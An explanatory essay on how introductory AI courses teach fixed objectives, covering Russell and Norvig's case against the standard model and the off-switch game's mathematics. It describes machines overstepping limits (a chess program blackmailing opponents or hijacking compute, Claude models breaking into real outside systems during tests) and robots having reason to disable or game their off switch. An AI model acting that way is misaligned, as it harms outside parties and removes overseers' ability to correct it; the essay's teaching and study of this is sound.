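# Teaching the Problem with Fixed Objectives in Introductory AI Courses

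## What an introductory AI course teaches about objectives

In an introductory course on artificial intelligence (AI), students learn to write programs that look for the actions that best meet an objective. A person has fixed this objective in advance, as a goal, a cost function or a score, and students don't have to ask whether it is a good one. The field's most used textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has included a warning about this since its fourth edition in 2020. In the first chapter, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig tell students that building machines around a fixed objective is probably the wrong approach in the long run, because outside games and puzzles people find it hard to write down everything they want. They also concede that almost all of the book's technical material follows that approach.

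### The usual course

Many of these courses cover similar topics in a similar order. The spring 2026 schedule for CS480 at George Mason University (2026) is a fair example. After an introduction, students spend a week on search, which means finding a sequence of steps from a starting point to a goal, as a route planner does. They spend the next week on constraint satisfaction, which means choosing values for a set of variables without breaking any rules, as in a timetable where no teacher can be in two rooms at once. They then study game playing, called adversarial search, and have a first lecture on uncertainty and utilities. The next topics are Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematics for planning when the result of an action depends partly on chance, and reinforcement learning, in which a program finds a good way of acting by trial and error. Students also spend four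 weeks on probabilistic inference, which means working out how likely one thing is from evidence about others, and three on machine learning, from simple classifiers to neural networks.

Other courses divide their time differently. *Teaching AI Interactively* (2026) describes a survey course that covers four main topics: search, reasoning with uncertainty, probabilistic reasoning through time, and machine learning. It has about 300 students in a normal spring. Gao's *CSE150B* (2026), a ten-week course at the University of California, San Diego, concentrates on search, games, MDPs, reinforcement learning and constraint solving. Its five assignments are a gridworld (a small map of squares), the number-sliding game 2048, blackjack, the board game Gomoku and Sudoku. The rules of blackjack define winning, so students don't have to work out the objective themselves. By contrast, the University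 of Wisconsin-Madison's *CS540 Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) spends its first eight weeks almost entirely on machine learning.

The nearest thing to an official outline for an AI course comes from the recommendations for computer science degrees that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the engineers' society IEEE publish about once a decade. Universities and colleges around the world use them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*. The AI chapter of the latest set, ACM's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), includes a model course with 12 hours of machine learning, nine of search, five of probability, four of introduction and four of knowledge representation (ways of writing facts down so that a program can reason with them). Another four hours, on applications and social impact, are spread across the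 term.

AI takes up little of the degree. *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guidelines give it 12 of 270 core hours, up from none in 2013. Even some of the 66 AI majors whose requirements the paper analyzed ask for a machine learning course instead of a general AI course. So for many students, one introductory course is probably the only place they would meet a general account of what an AI system is for.

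Chatbots can now do most of the homework in an introductory AI course, but courses have not necessarily dropped the old material. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a redesign at the University of Washington Bothell that abolished exams and required students to use AI, but kept search, adversarial search, MDPs and reinforcement learning.

Many of these courses draw on two bodies of teaching material. One is Russell and Norvig's textbook, which was first published in 1995 and is now more than a thousand pages long. Over 1,300 universities use it, according to the author note in *Human Compatible*, Russell's later book for general readers. The textbook starts with search and games, then covers logic, planning, probability and decision making, followed by machine learning, language, robotics and vision. A chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety comes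 near the end.

The other is CS188, the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley, where Russell is a professor. Students there write programs that steer the arcade character Pac-Man, and instructors at other universities have borrowed the slides and projects. According to a description of the fall 2016 course on edX, students' agents would "optimize actions for arbitrary reward structures". The methods work for any rewards the programmer supplies, whether or not those rewards are sensible.

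### Rational agents and expected utility

The idea of a rational agent connects these topics. In the first lecture of *CS 188* in spring 2021, Russell and Song defined an agent as an entity that perceives and acts, and a rational agent as one that selects the actions that maximize its expected utility. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "rational". Dragan and Abbeel (2021), who taught the course that fall, defined "rational" as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals" and added that it concerns only which decisions the agent makes, not the thinking behind them. By this definition, a chess program that finds the best move by brute force is as rational as one that reasons like a grandmaster, and a program can be perfectly rational in pursuing a silly goal.

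A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome a number: the higher the number, the better the outcome. Since an agent can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it needs an average. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(s)

Here a is the action, s is a possible outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of s if the agent takes a, and U(s) is the utility of s.

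Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital can reach a ward by a short corridor or a long one. The short corridor is clear 80% of the time, and the designer scores a quick delivery at 10. The other 20% of the time, the robot meets a crowd and holds everyone up, which the designer scores at −20. The expected utility of the short corridor is therefore 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4. The long corridor is slow but always clear, so its utility is always 6, and a rational robot takes it.

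If the designer had scored the crowd at −5, the short corridor would come to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7, and the robot would go that way instead. The robot's choice changes at a score of −10. The robot can test its probabilities by counting how often the corridor is clear, but it has nothing to test the −20 against. That number is the designer's guess at how much a delay matters to the people in the corridor, and the robot uses it as if it were a fact.

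Most units of the course use a number like this. In search it is the path cost, the total cost of all the steps, which the algorithm tries to minimize. In a game it is the terminal value, a score for each way the game can end, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In an MDP it is the reward, a number that the agent receives at each step and whose total over time it tries to maximize. The counterpart in machine learning is the loss function, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Probabilistic inference doesn't need such a number, since one can calculate the chance of rain without judging whether rain is good. Deciding whether to take an umbrella does require utilities, and George Mason's lectures on probability move on to decision networks, which combine probabilities with utilities.

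### The standard model and the value alignment problem

Russell and Norvig call this approach the standard model, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine treats it as complete and correct and optimizes it. They point out that other fields work the same way. In control theory, a controller minimizes a cost function. In operations research, the mathematics of running operations such as airlines and warehouses, a policy maximizes a sum of rewards. Statisticians choose a decision rule to minimize a loss function, and the decision maker in an economics textbook maximizes utility or some measure of social welfare. Russell and Song told their class that all these fields take utility to be "fixed, known, and exogenously specified" (specified from outside the problem). A student who has studied some economics or statistics has therefore already met the assumption, quite possibly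 without anyone pointing it out.

Russell objects to the usual definition of machine intelligence, which says a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve *its* objectives. Russell and Song contrast this with a beneficial machine, whose actions we can expect to achieve *our* objectives. Both definitions pick out the same behavior if the designers have copied human wishes into the machine perfectly. If they have left something out, the machine can achieve its objectives without achieving ours, and more intelligence can then make matters worse because the machine is better at pursuing the wrong objectives.

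The value alignment problem is the problem of making the objective we give a machine match what we want. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016), which draws on an interview with Russell, gives the example of a household robot whose owner asks for a tasty, high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat. The robot cooks the family's cat. Its planning was sound, but its objective included protein and left out the family's feelings about the cat.

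A designer can add a line about cats to the objective. People disagree about whether designers can keep adding lines until the objective includes everything important. The objective for Sudoku is complete from the start, which is why assignments in an introductory course rarely reveal the problem.

The ACM guidelines do not name the value alignment problem either. An instructor could raise it under two topics, a core one on how to deal with "underspecified or ill-posed problems" and an optional one on inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from their choices. Pisan introduced it in the first week. Students played *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game about a machine whose purpose is to make paperclips, and then wrote a short paper on several ideas, including value alignment.

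### Turing's and Wiener's warnings

Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, raised a version of this worry before the courses existed. He presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio discussion programme from Manchester. He thought that machines that could think would soon outstrip human powers: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control." Russell and Song put the passage on a slide. In it, Turing warns about machines gaining power but does not specify what they would be trying to do.

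Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), came closer to the present argument. When he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), checkers programs could already learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also warned that a machine that learns strategy from a war game may win on points at the cost of national survival, if the rules for victory differ from what the country wants. He wrote that if people cannot step in once the machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

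Wiener's argument depends largely on speed. He feared machines that act so fast that people lack the information to intervene before the damage is done. If the machine had been slower, or its owner quicker, the surplus bottles would have been only a nuisance. Russell and Norvig instead emphasize intelligence, arguing that a wrong objective has worse consequences in a more capable system. Wiener asked for greater care over the purpose, whereas they propose not to put a definite purpose into the machine at all.

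### Three principles for a new model

Russell's alternative, which the spring 2021 slides call a new model for AI, has three principles:

1. The machine has a single aim, which is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start it does not know for certain what people prefer.
3. It learns about those preferences from the way people behave.

The first principle alone would change little, since a confident designer could write down a guess at human preferences and return to the standard model. The second makes that guess provisional, so the hospital robot would treat the −20 as an estimate, and complaints from people in the corridor would be a reason to revise it. The robot might also have a reason to ask before its first trip. Russell and his colleagues have formalized the principles in models called assistance games and the off-switch game.

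Russell and Song presented the standard model as a special case of the new model, in which a person can program the objective into the machine exactly and correctly. This gives instructors a good reason to keep teaching shortest paths and chess with the objective given, because those problems meet that condition.

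## The argument in the textbook's first chapter

Russell and Norvig make their case in two short passages of chapter 1. In Section 1.1.5, "Beneficial machines", they argue that the standard model is inadequate. This section comes directly after the passage that introduces the rational agent and the standard model, so students read the objection almost as soon as they learn the idea. In Section 1.5, "Risks and Benefits of AI", which closes the chapter, Russell and Norvig connect the model's fault with the fear that people could lose control of machines. Both passages mix reasoning with examples, and some of the examples support the argument less than they seem to.

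### Objectives inside and outside games

*Artificial Intelligence* starts its argument with tasks that people have invented. Chess and shortest-path problems come with an objective built in, and Russell and Norvig accept that the standard model suits these tasks. They then say that an objective becomes harder to specify completely and correctly as machines move into the real world.

The chapter's example is a self-driving car that has to reach its destination safely. Every trip carries some risk of injury, because other drivers make mistakes and equipment fails. A car that put safety strictly first would therefore stay in the garage.

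An engineer could try to fix this by giving the car a score for progress and a penalty for injuries and letting it balance the two, but someone would have to choose the penalty. Suppose a faster style of driving saves two minutes a trip and causes one extra injury in every ten million trips. For each extra injury, passengers save 20 million minutes, or about 38 years. The designer cannot determine by measuring the road whether the time saved justifies the extra injury. Russell and Norvig add other questions, such as how much the car may annoy other drivers and how gently it should brake to avoid shaking up its passenger. They call these questions "difficult to answer a priori", meaning before the car is on the road.

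The section moves from the difficulty of transferring objectives to what to do "if we cannot transfer those objectives perfectly". The car example shows only the difficulty, because a manufacturer can settle on some numbers and passengers will put up with slightly clumsy braking. Russell (2022) uses a better example in *If We Succeed*, an essay written after the textbook. It describes a system that recommends medical treatments, where the preferences that matter belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers and others. Nobody knows these preferences at the start of each case, and even careful designers can't write down the wishes of a patient who has not yet fallen ill.

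### Resetting the system, and making it more intelligent

Researchers can easily fix a wrong objective in a laboratory or a simulation by resetting the system, correcting the objective and trying again. Russell and Norvig say this approach is no longer viable for increasingly capable systems in the real world.

That is too strong as it stands, because companies correct software after release all the time, but they can't reset the world in which it has been running. Russell, in *Human Compatible*, gives the example of the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Their designers typically set them to maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item. An algorithm can raise this number by showing people what they already like, or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell argues that people with extreme political views are more predictable.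 A company could replace the objective overnight, but that would not restore its users' earlier opinions. Russell also counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. That is a much larger claim, since we can't tell from the incentive alone how much the algorithms changed people.

The next step, that a wrong objective does more harm in a more intelligent system, follows almost directly from the usual definition of machine intelligence, but it depends on two conditions. First, the mistake has to matter. A car with a slightly wrong weight on comfort will brake slightly too hard, however intelligent it is. Second, the machine has to keep treating the objective as final. A more intelligent machine might work out what its designers meant, but in the standard model this would not change what it does, because the objective does not include what they meant.

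Russell is less careful in the 2022 essay, where he writes that a highly competent machine, combined with people's imperfect ability to specify their preferences, is enough "to assure catastrophe". The textbook's claim that the harm grows with intelligence is easier to defend.

### Chess beyond the board

Russell and Norvig then return to chess, which had seemed unproblematic. They imagine a machine intelligent enough to act beyond the chessboard. To improve its chances, it might hypnotize or blackmail its opponent, bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent is thinking, or hijack extra computing power. They argue that this behavior would not be insane, because it is "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective".

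This is a thought experiment, but it supports the argument better than the car example does because it shows that an objective is complete only relative to what the machine can do. "Win the game" is a complete objective for a program that can only choose legal moves, but if the program can also send messages and spend money, the objective omits every rule of decent behavior away from the board. The designer could penalize bribery, but the program could still resort to blackmail.

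It also suggests limiting what the machine can do, a remedy Russell and Norvig don't pursue in this section. Russell comes close to it in his 2022 essay, where he allows a fixed objective wherever people can specify what they want completely "within the machine's scope of action". Most student assignments are safe for this reason. A Pac-Man program cannot leave the maze, so it does no harm that its score leaves out the world outside.

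### From an incomplete objective to an uncertain machine

Since nobody can anticipate every way a fixed objective might go wrong, Russell and Norvig conclude that a machine should pursue our objectives while being "necessarily uncertain as to what they are". They say such a machine has an incentive to act cautiously, ask permission, learn about people's preferences by observing them, and defer to human control.

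The word "necessarily" needs another premise, because designers' inability to specify an objective fully does not make the machine uncertain. If they leave something out, the machine will normally be certain of an incomplete objective, which is the problem the section describes. Russell supplies the missing premise in the 2022 essay. Human preferences are in people and not in machines, so whatever people say or do gives a machine only evidence of those preferences. A machine that pursues them and weighs the evidence properly will be uncertain, but only because someone has built it to work that way. The conclusion is therefore a recommendation about design, not a description of how machines with incomplete objectives behave.

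Uncertainty also makes no difference unless the machine can learn more. Russell concedes this too. Suppose θ stands for one of several objectives that people might have, and the machine gives each a probability P(θ). The expected utility of an action a is then:

EU(a) = Σ P(θ) × U(a, θ)

Once the machine has added up the terms, each action has a single score that no longer depends on θ. If no further evidence can arrive, the machine acts exactly like one with a fixed objective made up of those averages.

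A self-driving car might assign a 60% probability to its passenger being in a hurry and 40% to the passenger being prone to carsickness. A fast ride is worth 10 to a hurried passenger and −10 to a carsick one, while a gentle ride is worth 4 to either. The expected value of the fast ride is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 and that of the gentle ride is 4, so the car drives gently. A car with no uncertainty and fixed scores of 2 for the fast ride and 4 for the gentle one would do the same.

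Now suppose the car can ask, and the passenger answers truthfully. The car drives fast for a hurried passenger and gently for a carsick one, which gives an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. No fixed pair of scores for the two rides would produce this behavior, because the better ride depends on the answer. So for Russell, the main difference between the standard model and the new one is that in the new one, the machine gets information about preferences from people while it is running.

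The designers still have to give the machine an initial range of possible objectives, with a probability for each. If that range leaves out carsickness, the car has no reason to ask about it. Russell notes that the proof that such machines do people no net harm holds only under certain assumptions about these starting probabilities, and he lists how to set them as a central problem for every area of AI. Specifying a range may still be easier than writing one correct objective, since the designers only have to include the correct one among the possibilities.

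*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* describes other ways to respond to the failure of fixed objectives. One is a system that infers and follows human norms, proposed because norms are probably much easier to infer than values. Another is a collection of separate AI services, each with a bounded task, so that none optimizes over the long term. Russell and Norvig's reasons for giving up fixed objectives support these proposals about as well as they support the new model.

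### King Midas and the gorillas

In Section 1.5, Russell and Norvig use what they call the gorilla problem to discuss the position of humanity as a whole. Gorillas and humans descend from a primate that lived about seven million years ago, and gorillas now have essentially no control over their future. Russell and Norvig write that if superhuman AI would put humans in the same position, then perhaps we should stop work on AI and give up its benefits.

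The King Midas problem is that people get what they literally ask for and then regret it. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and regretted it once he had touched his food, his drink and his family. Russell and Norvig add that in such stories the third wish, "if there is one", is to undo the first two. The condition matters because people may not get a chance to undo what they asked for.

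The gorillas illustrate a loss of power and Midas illustrates a badly chosen objective, but neither is evidence about machines. Russell and Norvig make their argument by connecting the two. They point out that people design AI and did not receive it as a black box from outer space, so if machines did take control, the cause would be a design failure. They then identify that failure as putting a definite purpose into the machine.

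The gorilla comparison can't support this link. Gorillas didn't design humans, and no one gave our ancestors an objective that turned out badly for gorillas. The comparison makes it plausible that a less intelligent species can end up at the mercy of a more intelligent one, but it doesn't show how this would happen with machines. Russell describes other routes in the 2022 essay. A malicious person might deliberately deploy an unsafe system. People might also gradually let machines take over the management of civilization and become too feeble to run it themselves. The machines could then be giving people exactly the help they had asked for.

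### What changed between editions

Russell and Norvig call it "perhaps unfortunate" that almost all AI research has stayed within the standard model, which means that almost all of the book's technical material does too. They list a few exceptions: a result about off switches in chapter 16, assistance games in chapter 18 and inverse reinforcement learning in chapter 22. Chapter 27 covers two obstacles to the new model. People may not have consistent preferences, and their choices are an imperfect guide to the preferences they do have. Russell's 2022 essay illustrates the second obstacle with chess. A player who loses has made a mistake somewhere, and a machine that assumed people always act rationally might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

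The technical chapters could hardly have changed much. Russell says in the same essay that researchers still need to rebuild search, game playing, constraint satisfaction, planning and reinforcement learning without a fixed, known objective. In 2020 there was little of this work for a textbook to teach.

The third edition (2009) also contained a warning, but most of it came much later in the book. The table of contents in *Artificial Intelligence* shows no section on risks in chapter 1 of that edition. The chapter did have one sentence on making sure that AI is "Friendly", which *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes. In it, Russell and Norvig credited the concern to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, two writers on AI risk, and promised to return to it in chapter 26. That chapter has three and a half pages on the possibility that success in AI might end the human race.

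Russell and Norvig credited Omohundro with the idea that even a chess program could endanger society. They credited Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, with the example of a program that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. But they wrote in their own voice that specifying the right utility function "is not so easy". Their example was a machine that has to minimize human suffering. Since people will always find a way to suffer, its best course is to kill everyone as soon as possible. *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI*, a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, quotes these passages.

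Russell and Norvig had already seen the difficulty in 2009, but they later changed their diagnosis. In the third edition, designers may get the utility function wrong, and this is one of three sources of risk, alongside mistaken beliefs about the world and learning that leads to unintended behavior. In the fourth, the mistake is to rely on a fixed objective at all. The third edition does reject a "static utility function" in a paragraph on Yudkowsky, but on the grounds that circumstances and morals change. The fourth edition's reason applies even if nothing changes, because the machine never had the whole objective. The dangerous chess player also becomes Russell and Norvig's own example in the fourth edition, and moves from chapter 26 to chapter 1.

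The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* is still current. Its publisher, Pearson, was offering it on its US website in July 2026. The most recent Global Edition, dated July 2024, is also a fourth edition, but it numbers some chapters differently. For example, "Making Simple Decisions" is chapter 16 in the US book and chapter 15 in the global one.

### Why Russell wanted the change

The first edition, in 1995, ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the section pointed to possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. By the third edition, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, but most of them were outside mainstream AI research. By 2013, Russell had become convinced that what happens if AI succeeds was possibly the most important question facing humanity.

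Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), which he wrote with the center's staff, gives its aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems". Under the heading "Promoting the new model", the report lists how the center has spread its principles, including through *Human Compatible*, "a revised textbook edition", technical papers, talks at leading conferences and advice to governments. It explains this effort by saying that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored", and adds that the new model has to become the normal approach in mainstream AI and not remain with a small community of safety researchers.

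The first chapter is therefore partly advocacy, though most students will take the book for a neutral survey of the field. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Russell and Norvig are open about how little of the book follows the new model. But instructors who assign the chapter have good reason to tell students that the new model is a research program led by Russell. Because the progress report comes from Russell's center and Norvig is not among its authors, it is good evidence of how Russell regards the new edition but weaker evidence of why he and Norvig made each change.

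### Whether the argument fits language models

The fourth edition appeared before ChatGPT, and its examples are machines with one explicit objective. A large language model seems different, because its developers train it on a huge amount of human writing and nobody gives it a single goal to pursue. Russell (2024) concedes in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, that these models "are not optimizing a fixed objective".

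Russell thinks that training models to imitate human text makes matters worse. The people who wrote the text have goals, and he argues that the simplest way for a system to imitate something with goals is to have similar goals itself. The model would then pursue human goals for itself, when people want it to help them with theirs. As evidence, he mentions chatbots that have tried to persuade users to marry them, a goal that is normal for a person but deviant for a machine.

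This reply is weaker than the argument in the textbook. An appeal to simplicity makes it plausible, but not certain, that language models acquire goals. A model could propose marriage without having acquired a goal, merely because it had learned how people write love letters. The reply is also a different argument. In the 2022 essay, Russell wrote that the dangerous objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted", but two years later he was worried about goals that no one had inserted. Both arguments are about machines whose objectives differ from ours, but the advice to stop writing down fixed objectives addresses only objectives that people insert.

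The textbook's reassurance that AI is not a black box from outer space also looks less convincing. In the 2024 talk, Russell complained that people who speak of "making AI safe" treat AI systems as if they had arrived in an alien spaceship. He wants developers to build AI systems from components they understand. He also mentioned that Norvig thinks the basic template for general-purpose AI already exists, which Russell doubts. If Norvig is right, the first chapter's account of the danger only loosely fits the most important systems.

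Developers still use fixed objectives to train language models, however. They first train a model to predict the next word of a text by reducing its prediction error, which is a loss function. Later they usually train it with rewards, for instance for answers that people rate highly or for code that passes a test. A badly chosen reward can teach a model bad habits, so Russell and Norvig's warning applies to whoever chooses it. But the finished model doesn't necessarily treat the reward as its goal.

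Chatbots have something in common with the new model by Russell's own test, because they receive information about preferences while they are running. Users say what they want, correct the answers and change their minds.

People also set explicit objectives when they use language models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into an outside organization's real systems, and it later disclosed a fourth. In the first three, testers had set Claude a "capture the flag" challenge. They told it that its objective was to break into another machine on the network and retrieve a secret piece of information, but they didn't specify how. They also told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access,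 which was false because of a misconfiguration.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents, and it arranged for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate them independently. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

This is close to Russell and Norvig's chess player. Capturing the flag is a good objective inside a closed test network but a dangerous one for a machine that can get out. The testers had also misled Claude about where it was, and a mistake about the facts is a separate source of risk, as the third edition recognized. Uncertainty about human preferences would not have been enough to prevent the break-ins, because a model that was unsure whether people wanted it to attack real companies could still go ahead if it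 was confident that the companies were not real.

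## The textbook's mathematics of uncertain objectives

Russell and Norvig tell students in their first chapter that a machine unsure what people want has a reason to defer to them. In Chapter 16, they prove this for a small decision problem, the off-switch game. Students can also work by hand through versions of the main ideas in the later chapters on uncertain objectives, and of most of the objections.

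### The off-switch game

In chapter 16, a robot called Robbie has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, who is busy. Let u be the utility of the booking to Harriet, which is positive if she would be glad of the room and negative if she wouldn't. Harriet knows u, but Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. Robbie has three options:

- It can act, by booking the room without giving Harriet a chance to stop it. The result is worth u.
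- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can wait, by proposing the booking and letting Harriet decide. The result is worth u if she agrees and 0 if she switches Robbie off.

Robbie's aim is to maximize Harriet's utility, so the two of them share the same payoff. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, introduced the problem and first solved it for a person who always decides correctly. Such a Harriet agrees when u is positive and switches Robbie off when u is negative, so waiting produces whichever is larger, u or 0. Writing E for an expected value, the three options are worth:

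- Act: E[u]
- Switch off: 0
- Wait: E[max(u, 0)]

Whatever u turns out to be, max(u, 0) is at least as large as u and at least as large as 0. Its average must then be at least as large as the average of u and at least as large as 0:

E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0)

So waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options.

Russell and Song, in *Decision Networks and VPI*, give an example in which u is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Acting is worth the midpoint of the range, 10, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie waits, there is a 40% chance that u is negative and Harriet stops the booking, and a 60% chance that u is positive, with an average of 30. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18. The gain of 8 over acting comes entirely from avoiding the bookings Harriet would stop, which make up 40% of the range and have an average u of −20.

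This is a calculation of the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it decides. In the same lecture, Russell and Song calculate the value of a weather forecast to someone who may need an umbrella. The best choice has an expected utility of 70 without the forecast and 76.4 with it, so the forecast is worth 6.4. In the hotel example, Harriet's decision is worth 8 to Robbie in the same sense.

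Waiting is the better choice for Robbie because Harriet's decision depends on u. Suppose the switch were faulty and turned Robbie off at random 40% of the time. Waiting would then be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and Robbie would do better to bypass the switch. Harriet also turns Robbie off 40% of the time, but she picks the right cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw the same contrast between a person and a bolt of lightning.

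### What "uncertain" has to mean

Robbie has a positive incentive to let Harriet switch it off only if it is unsure whether u is positive or negative. In chapter 1, Russell and Norvig state the result more broadly, saying that a machine has this incentive "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". If u lies between 10 and 60, Robbie is unsure how much Harriet wants the room but certain that she wants it, and acting and waiting are both worth 35. If u lies between −60 and −10, Robbie knows that the booking is a bad idea, and switching itself off is as good as waiting.

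Waiting is strictly better than both alternatives only if u might be negative and might be positive. Its advantage over the better alternative is the smaller of two amounts:

min(E[max(−u, 0)], E[max(u, 0)])

The first amount is the harm Harriet prevents, which is the gain over acting. The second is the benefit she lets through, which is the gain over switching off. In Russell and Song's example, these are 8 and 18, so the advantage is 8, the smaller of the two.

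Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this condition in their theorem. Chapter 16 also says that acting and deferring are equally good when Robbie is already certain that Harriet likes the proposal, so within the textbook only the chapter 1 summary overstates the result. A slide in Russell's *Provably Beneficial AI* (2019) overstates it in the same way, saying that the robot has a positive incentive without stating the condition.

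The "only if" in the summary also covers just one kind of incentive. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a lecture from the University of Amsterdam, Nalisnick describes another, in which designers add a reward for shutting down on request. A machine with that reward could be certain of its objective and still shut down. But if the reward is too large, the machine will try to get people to switch it off.

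### People who make mistakes

The proof assumes that Harriet never presses the switch by mistake and never fails to press it when she should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

The hotel example can show how much error is too much. Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability e, however much is at stake. When she is wrong, she stops the good bookings and allows the bad ones, which gives an average of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Waiting is then worth:

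18 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 18 − 26e

This is more than the value of acting, which is 10, as long as e is below 8/26, or about 31%. Robbie can tolerate a fairly unreliable Harriet because it knows so little itself.

A more confident Robbie should tolerate far fewer errors from Harriet. If u lies between −10 and 90, acting is worth 40 and waiting for a Harriet who is never wrong is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she is wrong with probability e, waiting is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Robbie should act without waiting for her if she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

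Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. The probability that Harriet allows the booking is:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u/β))

The number β measures how unreliable Harriet is. If β is 10, she allows a booking worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 50 more than 99% of the time. As in the simpler model, Robbie's reason to wait gets stronger as its uncertainty grows and weaker as Harriet becomes less reliable.

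The most serious limit on the off-switch game as an argument about safety is that a machine becomes more confident as it learns more about people, so it has less reason to defer to them. Some AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. A defender can fairly reply that a machine whose confidence is justified ought to overrule a mistaken person, as a self-driving car should overrule a toddler. But people most need the switch when a machine is confident and wrong, and in that case, under the game's mathematics, the machine has no reason to keep the switch working.

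Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in the model. In the game, Robbie can learn about u only from Harriet's decision. If Robbie had another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, study that source and then decide for itself.

### The cost of asking, and too much doubt

The basic game assumes that asking Harriet doesn't bother her. If an interruption lowers her payoff by c, waiting is worth 18 − c, and Robbie should ask only if c is less than 8. For the more confident Robbie, the gain from asking a perfect Harriet was only 0.5, so even a small annoyance would outweigh it. The result that waiting is never worse therefore holds only when giving feedback doesn't lower the human's payoff. Later researchers credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with this point.

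A designer who tries to avoid both problems by making the robot very unsure of itself can make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this by varying Robbie's built-in uncertainty in a version of the game where it receives a noisy report of Harriet's preference before it chooses. Harriet did best when Robbie was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened Robbie's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Nalisnick makes a similar point about automation. If a machine always assigns some probability to harm, it always asks, and its owner still has to make every decision.

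Russell argues that a robot can be useful even when it has serious doubts about human preferences. In his example, someone tells a robot to fetch coffee. The instruction is evidence that the person values coffee more than the robot would otherwise have assumed. The robot may have no idea how much the person cares about the vase in the hall, but this doesn't matter as long as it leaves the vase alone. Russell argues that leaving things alone is usually safe, because people have already arranged the world more or less to suit their preferences. This rule is sensible for fetching coffee, but less helpful when the whole job is to change something.

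### A robot that knows things Harriet does not

In the basic game, Robbie's only disadvantage is that it doesn't know u, and Harriet knows everything that Robbie knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption about Harriet's knowledge. Russell is a co-author, so this objection comes from inside the research program.

Their main example is an assistant that may help someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that suits either the old version or the new one, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

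| Her computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before it runs the code. A user with version 1.0 faces an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. A user with version 2.0 faces an average of (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. Overall this policy is worth 1.

The user and the assistant can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, so the payoffs in the four cases are 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. Even though the user makes no mistakes and the assistant shares her payoff exactly, the best policy is sometimes to act without asking her.

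The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then refuse both bad combinations, which would raise the average to (3 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is an optimal policy. But if it can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less.

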